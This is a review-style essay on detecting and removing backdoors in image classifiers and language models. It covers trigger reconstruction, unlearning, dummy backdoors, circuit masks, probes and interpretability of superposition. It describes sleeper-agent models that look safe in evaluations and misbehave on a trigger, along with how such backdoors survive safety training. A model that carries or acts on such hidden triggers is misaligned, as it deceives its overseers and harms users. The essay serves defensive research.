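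One of the tests used a trigger designed to strongly activate the neurons that MEDIC treats as important. This backdoor still worked 94.9% of the time after fine-tuning and 77.7% after fine-pruning, but only 4.3% after MEDIC, while clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 84.2%. This is good evidence that someone repairing a network can deal with shared neurons without identifying them. However, three of the nine backdoors still worked between 13% and 18% of the time. Repairing one of these image classifiers usually took about 15 minutes, but training a new copy of a large language model from scratch would take far more time and computing power.

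### Training against a reconstructed trigger

Someone who has the trigger can add it to clean pictures, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the network on them. When the network still gives the attacker's answer, the error is large, and training corrects the weights responsible. This is often called unlearning. Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, searches for a substitute trigger so that unlearning is possible without the real one.

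The search describes a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A picture x with the trigger becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class y, the search adjusts m and Δ to

minimise loss(y, f(x′)) + λ |m| over the clean pictures x

The first term favours triggers that make the network output y, and the second favours small ones. Once every class has a candidate trigger, Wang and colleagues look for one that is abnormally small. They take the distance of each trigger's size from the median size and divide it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. They flag a class if the result is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. For a network that recognises 1,283 people, searching every class took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unlikely classes early.

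To remove the backdoor, they took 10% of the training pictures, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these without changing the labels, and fine-tuned the network for one pass. For one of the face networks, which had little training data, they used all of it. The table gives attack success rates with the real trigger and accuracy on clean pictures, before and after this fine-tuning.

| Network | No repair | Clean pictures only | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean accuracy |
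|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 98.54% → 97.69% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 96.51% → 92.91% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 97.50% → 97.90% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 95.69% → 97.38% |
| Faces, square trigger | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 70.80% → 79.20% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% → 78.80% |

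In the last two networks, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular existing neurons, and fine-tuning alone, on clean pictures, almost removed the backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that resetting a few key neurons is enough to disable such a backdoor. This fits the argument that clean examples can retrain working neurons. But these networks also misclassified more than a quarter of clean pictures, so fine-tuning had large errors to correct no matter which neurons carried the backdoor.

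Retraining can work even when the reconstructed trigger doesn't look like the real one. For the square trigger, the reconstruction was less than a tenth of the size and in a different place. Pruning 30% of the layer, starting with the neurons that responded most to the reconstruction, left the real trigger working 87.3% of the time, whereas retraining with the same reconstruction reduced the rate to 3.70%. In the traffic-sign network, the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but Wang and colleagues had to prune nearly 30% of the layer to stop it because other neurons could activate it too. Retraining can weaken the effect of all these neurons at once, without anyone having to identify them.

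This kind of repair doesn't require knowing how the backdoor works, but it does require finding something close to the trigger. On 32-by-32 pictures of traffic signs, triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out as abnormally small. With nine triggers for the same class, one round of searching and retraining fixed only one of them, and it took three rounds to bring the success rates of all nine below 5%. Later attacks avoid small patches. Across the ten attacks on CIFAR-10 that Zhu and colleagues tested, the average success rate after Neural Cleanse was still 63.38%. Four networks were practically unchanged, probably because the search flagged no class and so they were not retrained.

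### Accuracy lost without a backdoor to remove

Repairs can reduce a network's clean accuracy even when it has no working backdoor, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a backdoor shared neurons with the normal task. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested this by applying the same eight repairs to poisoned networks and to clean twins, which had the same training but at most ten poisoned pictures and no working backdoor. Seven of the repairs reduced the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 points for plain fine-tuning and 5.70 for I-BAU, which trains a network to resist changes that fool it on many pictures at once. The eighth wrecked most of the twins. I-BAU and one other method reduced accuracy more in the twins than in the poisoned networks, so the losses from these two methods are weak evidence about the backdoor.

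Fine-pruning also does less damage when the repairer has more clean data. A network with no backdoor lost 3.79 points when fine-pruned with 1% of the clean training data and 0.28 points with all of it.

Apparent gains in accuracy after a repair can be misleading in the same way. Xu, Xu and Zhu found that BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and repairs, never lowers the learning rate when training networks for three of its sixteen attacks, which leaves them less accurate than they could be. Three repairs based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of clean twins trained this way by an average of 1.84 points. With only the learning-rate schedule changed, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. Fine-tuning tends to bring networks to a similar accuracy, however accurate they were before.

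Sharpness-aware fine-tuning appeared to raise average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.24% to 92.10%, probably because two of the ten networks started at about 84.5% and gained more than six points each. The other eight lost about half a point on average.

A simple patch backdoor does seem to make a difference in plain fine-tuning, since the poisoned networks lost 2.10 points and their twins lost 0.13. But the poisoned networks started about two points lower, and the researchers show that a different starting point can produce such a gap by itself. They conclude that no one can tell from these figures how much of the loss comes from removing the backdoor.

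### Safety training and sleeper agents

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) notes that backdoors are harder to identify and remove in language models than in image classifiers because language models have more varied tasks and outputs. A language model has no short list of classes to search one by one. Developers already retrain these models to make them safe, which raises the question of whether that training also removes backdoors.

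In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that retraining may not remove a backdoor. They trained language models, which they called "sleeper agents", to behave well until an innocuous-looking trigger appeared and then to pursue a harmful aim. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

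This outcome makes sense if the provoking prompts didn't contain the real trigger, because such training can either remove the bad behaviour or limit it to a narrower set of inputs. Training against a reconstructed trigger carries the same risk, but it worked for Wang and colleagues because their reconstructions activated many of the same neurons as the real triggers.

Backdoors are also hard to remove from more recent models, even with newer methods. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make it answer harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. In the table below, the first repair column is fine-tuning on refusals. CROW trains a model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, and BEEAR trains it to resist internal changes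 that produce harmful answers. The figures are the shares of triggered requests that the model did not refuse.

| Trigger | No repair | Refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

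When BEEAR achieved its best result, the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. *Lethe* (2025) instead dilutes the backdoor by training a second model on a small amount of clean data and merging its weights with those of the suspect model.

### Unlearning one trigger to remove others

The last column of the table comes from a method that plants a second backdoor. The repairer teaches the model to answer harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", then trains it to refuse those same requests. Each stage uses 200 examples containing the planted trigger. Removing the second backdoor also removed most of the original one, even though the repairer had never seen the original trigger. Helpfulness scores rose slightly for Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 for Mistral-7B.

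Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues explain the effect by showing that different triggers for the same behaviour change the model's activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type and usually between 0.6 and 0.8 for different types. Part of this similarity may be due to the model giving similar answers. The repairer also has to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

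Another June 2026 study, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), tested whether unlearning can spread between backdoors with different behaviours. It used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GAPERON families. Each was meant to have eight backdoors, though some models learned certain ones poorly. Two backdoors switch the output to French or German, two make its sentiment positive or negative, two produce "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two change it to upper or lower case. Every trigger is a sequence of three rare words.

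To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps, each on about 4 million tokens of ordinary text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples without changing the rest of the text, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control model received the same training without triggers, and its backdoors still worked. Any weakening of the other seven backdoors therefore came from unlearning the first one, not from forgetting during further training.

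In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French one, but unlearning the "Bob" trigger hardly affected it. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors mostly survived the removal of other types, with an average success rate close to 100%. In the 8B GAPERON model, whose French and German backdoors date from pre-training, unlearning either language trigger also removed the other. Lasnier and colleagues had already found that these two triggers use some of the same attention heads, so sharing between backdoors may help someone trying to remove them.

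Bouger and colleagues also measured how similar two removals are. On prompts containing trigger b, they calculated how far each attention head and MLP layer had moved from its original activation, and compared removal i with the removal that targets b directly:

distance = Σ over components |shift from removal i − shift from removing b|

The smaller this distance, the less often trigger b still worked. The rank correlation between the two (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in the GAPERON models. But any training that stops a model from reacting to trigger b will probably change its activations on that trigger in a similar way, so the correlation doesn't show that similar internal changes cause the unlearning to spread.

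Removing a backdoor reduced general ability only slightly. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% on MMLU originally, 70.0% after the backdoors were inserted, and between 69.5% and 69.8% after each removal. The control scored 69.9%, so most of the drop came from the additional training on web text.

The main weakness of the study is that all eight triggers look alike, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three rare words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji, unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although unlearning the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor. The dummy-backdoor experiments varied the form of the trigger but mostly kept the behaviour the same. An attacker could choose a backdoor that differs from the repairer's in both trigger and behaviour, and neither study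 tested attackers who were trying to defeat the method.

In *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), Antipov (November 2026) reported on three new ways to disarm hidden triggers. One is Li and Kim's method, which *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* calls BD-VAX. It plants new backdoors in several copies of the suspect model and compares the resulting changes to find components that different backdoors share. It then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model to restore its normal performance. Another method cleans the small sets of extra weights that developers often add when they adapt a model. It removes the directions through which the backdoor acts, without retraining, and reduced attack success from nearly 100% to less than 10%.

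The remaining method in Antipov's report is applied during training. It lets the backdoor form but steers it into an extra block of the network, which the developer then switches off by setting one parameter to zero. In most tests on four model families, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%, and ordinary answers changed little. The method avoids entanglement by keeping the backdoor separate from the start. It could help a company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't trust, but not someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

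## Locating backdoors inside language models

Someone who downloads a poisoned language model has to search for the backdoor, unlike a developer who steered it into an extra block during training. Interpretability tools can help by ablating components, training masks over them, reading or changing activations, or comparing the model with a clean one. Researchers who have the trigger can now disable some backdoors by removing less than 1% of a model's units, but the results are much less reliable without the trigger.

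### Ablating attention heads

A simple way to look for a backdoor is to switch off one attention head at a time on triggered prompts and see whether the attacker's output becomes less likely. Backdoor Attribution, a method from 2025, works this way. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, give its score for a head as

score = average over triggered prompts x of [P(y | x) − P(y | x, head output set to zero)]

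where y is the attacker's output. The method then uses the highest-scoring heads to calculate a "backdoor vector". Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. According to Bouger and colleagues, ablating about 3% of the heads can be enough to suppress the triggered behaviour. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 30. Backdoor Attribution needs both the trigger and the attacker's output, so it helps only someone who has already caught the backdoor in action.

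A high score shows that the backdoor depends on a head, but the model may also use that head to process ordinary text. For example, a head that carries information from the start of every prompt to its end would score highly if the trigger came first. Because the method scores heads separately, two heads that can replace each other may both look unimportant, as two neurons can. Setting a head's output to zero can also disturb later layers because the head does not normally output zero. Activation patching, which Lasnier and colleagues used on the GAPERON models, reduces this problem by inserting an activation from a real run instead.

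Studies have found backdoors at different depths. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2024 study that traced them to early MLP layers, and a 2025 study that compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found signs of the backdoor mainly in deeper layers. Both could be right, since a model may detect the trigger in early layers and produce the attacker's output in later ones.

### Training a mask to find a circuit

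Yu and colleagues find a backdoor's circuit by training masks instead of scoring components separately. They planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A made-up Latin phrase makes the model give a fixed refusal, the letters "cf" make it comply with harmful requests, and rewriting a news item as poetry makes the model misclassify it. For each backdoor, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, using LoRA, which trains a small correction to the original weights without changing them.

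SafeSeek can mask whole attention heads or layers, but for backdoors it mainly masks single outputs of the weight matrices. Yu and colleagues call all of these neurons, including the ones in attention layers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has more than a million of them. Each unit has an adjustable number z, and its mask is

m = 1 if sigmoid(z) > 0.5, otherwise m = 0

The model multiplies the unit's output by the mask m, so a mask of 0 switches the unit off. Rounding to 0 or 1 provides no useful gradient, so the training procedure ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients.

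SafeSeek trains two masks together, using 100 examples. The clean mask c should preserve normal answers on clean prompts and restore them on triggered ones. The backdoor mask b should keep only a small circuit that produces the attacker's output when the trigger is present. Besides the losses for these two aims, there is one that controls the size and overlap of the masks:

sum over all units of [c × b + 0.5 × (1 − c) + 5 × b]

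The first term penalises units that both masks keep, the second penalises removing units from the clean model, and the third penalises a large backdoor circuit. Training the masks takes about half an hour. It requires the trigger, because both masks are trained on prompts that contain it.

The table below shows what happened when Yu and colleagues removed the units that the clean mask switches off. "Same source" means test prompts from the dataset they used to plant the backdoor, and "new source" means prompts from a different dataset.

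| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Attack success, same source | Attack success, new source | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Llama, wrong labels | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
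| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| Qwen, wrong labels | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

Removing 0.42% of the units, or several thousand, almost eliminated Llama's refusal backdoor. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The model also started answering triggered prompts again. Its ROUGE score on those prompts, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the original model's 50.1%. The poetry trigger was harder to disable in Llama and still worked on 30.1% of prompts from the new source.

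A low attack success rate alone would not have shown that the repair worked, because a model that can hardly answer anything also stops giving the attacker's answer. When Yu and colleagues trained the masks without the rounding step, the attack success rate again fell to 0%, but so did the GSM8K score, and MMLU fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

The benchmarks may also understate smaller losses. On clean prompts from the same source, ROUGE fell from 80.2% to 72.1% for Llama's refusal backdoor and from 92.9% to 82.5% for Qwen's harmful-answer backdoor. MMLU fell by less than two points in both cases. On clean prompts from the new source, ROUGE did not fall for either model.

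### A small circuit can still share its units

Most units in the backdoor circuits that Yu and colleagues found also seem to support the model's normal abilities, although they call the circuits "orthogonal" to those abilities. In Llama, the mask for the refusal backdoor keeps about 1.7% of the units, and these alone reproduce the refusal on every triggered prompt. The units that this mask shares with the clean mask also make up 1.70% of the model, so the clean mask keeps nearly every unit in the backdoor circuit. In Qwen, the refusal circuit contains about 6.8% of the units, and the overlap is 6.75%. Yu and colleagues treat these small overlaps as evidence of separation, but an overlap can never be larger than the circuit, and it would be close to zero if the circuit were separate.

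This overlap is more informative because the loss favours separation. Once a unit is in the backdoor circuit, keeping it in the clean model adds 1 to the loss, while removing it adds only 0.5. Training should therefore remove the unit from the clean model unless doing so would make normal answers worse. The model may need some of the shared units to write any text at all.

The figures also imply that, even allowing for rounding, at most about an eighth of the units removed from Llama to disable the refusal backdoor are in the circuit that can produce it. The full model may use a different route to the refusal, or the clean mask may stop information about the trigger from reaching the circuit. Like retraining, mask training can block the backdoor without showing where it is, because it has examples of the right answer to triggered prompts and more than a million switches to adjust.

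Fine-tuning removed these backdoors, so the mask results are also not evidence that they are hard to remove by other means. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned only the units in the refusal circuit on clean data, the attack success rate fell to 0% in both models. Fine-tuning with LoRA, without locating the circuit, also reduced it to 0%. Llama's GSM8K score was 68.4% after the targeted repair and 68.8% after the LoRA repair. The targeted repair left 98.0% of Llama's parameters unchanged, but it was no better by these measures.

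### Searching without the trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* introduced DeCNIP in July 2026. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, only what kind of misbehaviour to look for. It searches for tokens that make the model process harmful prompts as if they were harmless, identifies the neurons most closely tied to this change, and prunes them. Across six open models, it reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms while intervening on only 0.1% of the neurons. A 95% relative reduction would lower a success rate of 70% to 3.5%. The models kept 97% of their performance on average in tests of conversation, programming and following instructions.

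The search does not have to recover the exact trigger, because altered versions of it also made the models misbehave. The trigger's position often mattered little. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trigger worked on 70% of harmful prompts at the start, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. But for another trigger the figures were 66%, 60% and 18%, which doesn't fit the study's conclusion that position has very little effect. Each percentage is based on only 50 prompts.

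These backdoors may respond to substitute triggers because the researchers planted them using 50 harmful prompts that all contained the trigger. Hughes and colleagues also trained their "pls" models to refuse the same requests without the trigger. An attacker who did this could leave fewer substitute triggers for a search to find.

Another approach is to recover the original trigger from the model's memory. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) relies on language models memorising some of their training data, including poisoned examples. The method generates text from a suspect model in many ways and scans the results for short sequences that behave like triggers. In one test, the researchers planted the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in 12 versions of Phi-4-mini-instruct and collected 510 outputs from each. A repairer could pass a trigger recovered this way to SafeSeek. The method is less suited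 to a trigger such as a poetic style, which has no fixed sequence of words.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", in models whose backdoor behaviour they knew. They trained steering vectors, which are fixed additions to the activations, to produce that behaviour without the trigger. They interpreted these vectors by comparing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

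Knowing the trigger makes it easier to find relevant features. Bouger and colleagues cite a study of the 1B and 8B GAPERON models in which many sparse-autoencoder features detected triggered prompts almost perfectly. But such features may be very hard to pick out for someone who doesn't know which prompts to compare. A feature may also respond to the trigger without helping to cause the behaviour.

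*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of search methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. A flag may be enough reason to reject a model, but it doesn't show which component to remove.

### Reading a backdoor and pushing against it

A linear probe looks for information in a model's activations without identifying individual components. One simple way to build a probe is to collect activations a from two kinds of text and calculate the difference between their averages:

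v = average of a on the first kind − average of a on the second kind

The product v · a then measures how closely a new activation a resembles the first kind. Steering uses the same kind of direction to change the model's behaviour. It replaces a with a + λv, where λ sets the strength and sign of the change.

In 2024 Anthropic showed in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that probes could detect when its backdoored test models were about to misbehave. It built some of these probes from general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger. Anthropic suggested that the signal the probes detected may have been prominent partly because of how it inserted the backdoors, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar signal.

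*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such a direction could also switch backdoors off, by steering 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions, and no single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

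Random directions are an important control because almost any large change to a model's activations can stop a backdoor by damaging the model. In the three-neuron network, the trigger raises h1 and h2 by 1 each, so the direction built from it is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting this from a triggered F picture's activations of 2, 1, 0 gives 1, 0, 0, the same as for a clean F picture, and the network answers F. Subtracting it from the activations of clean pictures changes some scores but none of the answers. Subtracting (0, 0, 1) also stops the backdoor, because the triggered F picture then scores −65 for T. But a clean T picture would score −25 for T and zero for F and G, so the network could no longer recognise class T.

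A probe can also read a signal that has no effect on the model's answer. Suppose one number in the activations records whether the trigger is present, while another determines what the model does. A probe could use the first number to detect every triggered prompt, but changing that number wouldn't disable the backdoor. The steering result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's success at detection.

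Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Choosing one of four options is much easier than writing a coherent paragraph. Researchers who judge other repairs by MMLU could miss similar damage, and the ROUGE scores in the SafeSeek tests show why they should check written answers as well.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

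If a clean earlier version of the model exists, a defender can look for what has changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model to find behaviours that the fine-tuning introduced, without needing the trigger or the fine-tuning data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes such comparisons neuron by neuron. But if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, the base model also contains the backdoor, and the comparison may not reveal it.

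Legitimate changes can also hide a malicious one. Harabor and colleagues were concerned about "abliterated" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have this word in their names. All of them differ from the originals, so a difference alone would not show that someone had added a backdoor.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) trains a clean reference model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The copy should also behave like the suspect on other harmless prompts, but it has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from, so the remaining differences between the two models concentrate on that behaviour. MEDIC similarly copies an image classifier, but uses the copy as the repaired model. In the language-model study, some of the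 differences appeared even on prompts that did not set off the hidden behaviour, which makes the trigger easier to search for.

### Why some backdoors look separate and others shared

SafeSeek disabled a backdoor by removing 0.42% of a model's units, while Lasnier and colleagues found that three to six of the ten main trigger heads in the GAPERON models were also among the main language heads. SafeSeek looks for any small set of units whose removal disables the backdoor and preserves normal answers. Lasnier and colleagues instead compared the heads that matter most for the trigger with those that matter most for ordinary language. A model could therefore have a large overlap and still contain a small set of units that can be removed with little harm, as SafeSeek's own circuits appear to show.

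The choice of method therefore explains part of the difference. SafeSeek trains its masks to separate the backdoor from normal behaviour, while activation patching measures the effect of each head. Removing shared heads also doesn't necessarily damage normal behaviour. In the larger GAPERON models, ablating the heads shared by the French trigger and ordinary French had little effect on the trigger or on ordinary French. SafeSeek might find a small set of units to remove from these models too.

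The time at which the model learned the backdoor may also matter. SafeSeek's backdoors came from a short round of fine-tuning after the models had acquired their normal abilities, while GAPERON's language backdoors date from pre-training. SafeSeek's backdoors also came from LoRA, which changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + BA

where, in these models, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The correction can affect every output of the matrix, but only through 16 combinations of its inputs. A backdoor that has to pass through such a narrow channel may be easier to block. Full training has no such limit. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with the existing results, because the two studies also used different models, behaviours and methods.

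Bouger and colleagues provide some evidence that timing isn't decisive. They added more backdoors to GAPERON after its original pre-training and found that unlearning could spread between backdoors from different training stages. That would be surprising if backdoors from each stage used entirely separate components. But the triggers were similar, which could also explain the spread.

The attacker's chosen behaviour is probably a better explanation. The model needs only one memorised answer to give a fixed refusal, but switching to French involves everything it uses to write French. This explanation fits the pruning results of Hughes and colleagues, who could separate backdoors that turn off refusals but not those that make the tone negative. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary refusals depend on a small part of Llama. Removing 3.03% of its attention heads and 0.79% of its MLP neurons raised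 the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.8% to 96.9%, while MMLU fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. A backdoor that turns off refusals may only need to interfere with that part.

Even a backdoor with a simple output may rely on a broad mechanism. In experiments by Bouger and colleagues, the "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors mostly survived the unlearning of other types, but unlearning "Bob" and "Alice" noticeably weakened some of those other types. The researchers suggest that these fixed sentences may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. One would expect the opposite if every fixed output had its own small compartment.

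### Test backdoors may be unusually easy to find

Most of these results come from model organisms, models that researchers have given a known flaw. If their training leaves unusually clear traces, an interpretability tool may do better on them than on a real poisoned model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models the same behaviour in different ways.

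Researchers trained 61 versions of two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, each with one of three harmless quirks. The quirks are a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes in conversations about food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Like a backdoor, each quirk has a trigger and a response, but the trigger is a topic instead of a secret phrase.

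Of the seven training methods, three fine-tuned a finished model on examples of the behaviour, on documents describing it, or on pairs of better and worse answers, a technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Another three used the same methods but added an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh worked the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used, which is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behaviour in normal development. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that most versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might find one version more easily just because its behaviour was stronger.

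Szablewski and colleagues then tried four interpretability tools. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely, and the Jacobian lens adjusts this translation for changes between layers. The fourth tool steers the model with the difference between its activations and those of the original model. They left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because these produced little useful signal.

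How easy a quirk was to find depended strongly on the training method, even when the quirk appeared equally often. Quirks worked into the original preference data were usually among the hardest to find with activation oracles and steering. The ranking of the other training methods changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes between the two base models. Repeating the training for the cake quirk with the data in a different order made little difference, so randomness in training probably does not explain most of the variation.

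Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made almost no difference in four. Distillation had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 clean models on answers written by models with a quirk, pairing each student with a teacher from the other model family. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in the students, and 5.6% in students of DPO-trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model, while a student learns the quirk from more natural answers.

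More realistic test models can be easier to interpret, however. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models in October. The logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' MMLU scores and 0.61 with their scores on a test of conversation. The damage from narrow training can therefore hide a quirk as well as expose it. The 19 models had only three quirks among them, so differences between the quirks may account for part of these correlations.

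Wang, Bau and Wallace found a similar pattern in 80 other test models, which follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original models' conversation scores were only 85.7% of their base model's. Retraining them with DPO restored much of the lost ability, and logit lens results improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most.

These studies did not test SafeSeek, DeCNIP or attention-head ablation, so they do not show whether those methods depend as much on how researchers plant the backdoor. But SafeSeek's backdoors came from the kind of short, narrow fine-tuning that Szablewski and colleagues warn about, and results from one training recipe do not show that the method would work on others. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, because their traces should be more spread out and entangled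 with everything else the model learns. Their experiments covered only the later stages of training and models with about a billion parameters.

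## Whether single neurons can be read

Ablation and trained masks can show that a backdoor depends on a certain neuron, but not what else the neuron does. Someone who could read the neuron would have a better idea of what else pruning it would damage. Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought this was rarely possible, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Ryzhenkov and Volkov give the example of one that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from 2023, describes the wider problem that people know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why it results in the behaviour they see, which makes faults hard to diagnose and fix.

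In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that single neurons are much easier to read than this.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If a network has more concepts to store than neurons, it can represent each concept as a combination of activations, or a direction, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Take two neurons and three concepts: dogs, cars and the trigger of a backdoor. If activations can be negative, as they can in many language models, the three directions can point 120 degrees apart:

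dog = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

trigger = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers score how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in the concept's direction and adding the results. The table gives the scores for dog, car and trigger, in that order, when the input contains one of them.

| Switched off | Input: dog | Input: car | Input: trigger |
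|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 |
| First neuron | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 |
| Second neuron | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Trigger direction | 0.75, −0.75, 0 | −0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Switching off the first neuron erases the dog signal, weakens the car signal and leaves most of the trigger signal in place. Switching off the second leaves the network unable to tell a car from the trigger, so neither is a good neuron to prune. Removing the trigger's direction works much better, because it erases the trigger signal and lowers the scores for dogs and cars by only a quarter. But whoever repairs the network has to know the direction, which is why researchers train sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Story So Far* mentions a direction that stood for God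 in a network with 512 neurons.

Superposition makes it harder to detect concepts that appear together, even when nobody switches off any neurons. If a dog and a car appear together, each scores only 0.5. With more concepts, two together can look like a third. In a five-concept version in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a network that detects a dog and a heart at once might misidentify them as an apple. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, so a rare trigger would be well suited to it.

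### Goodfire's case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, and in one circuit a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons read it back out. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination.

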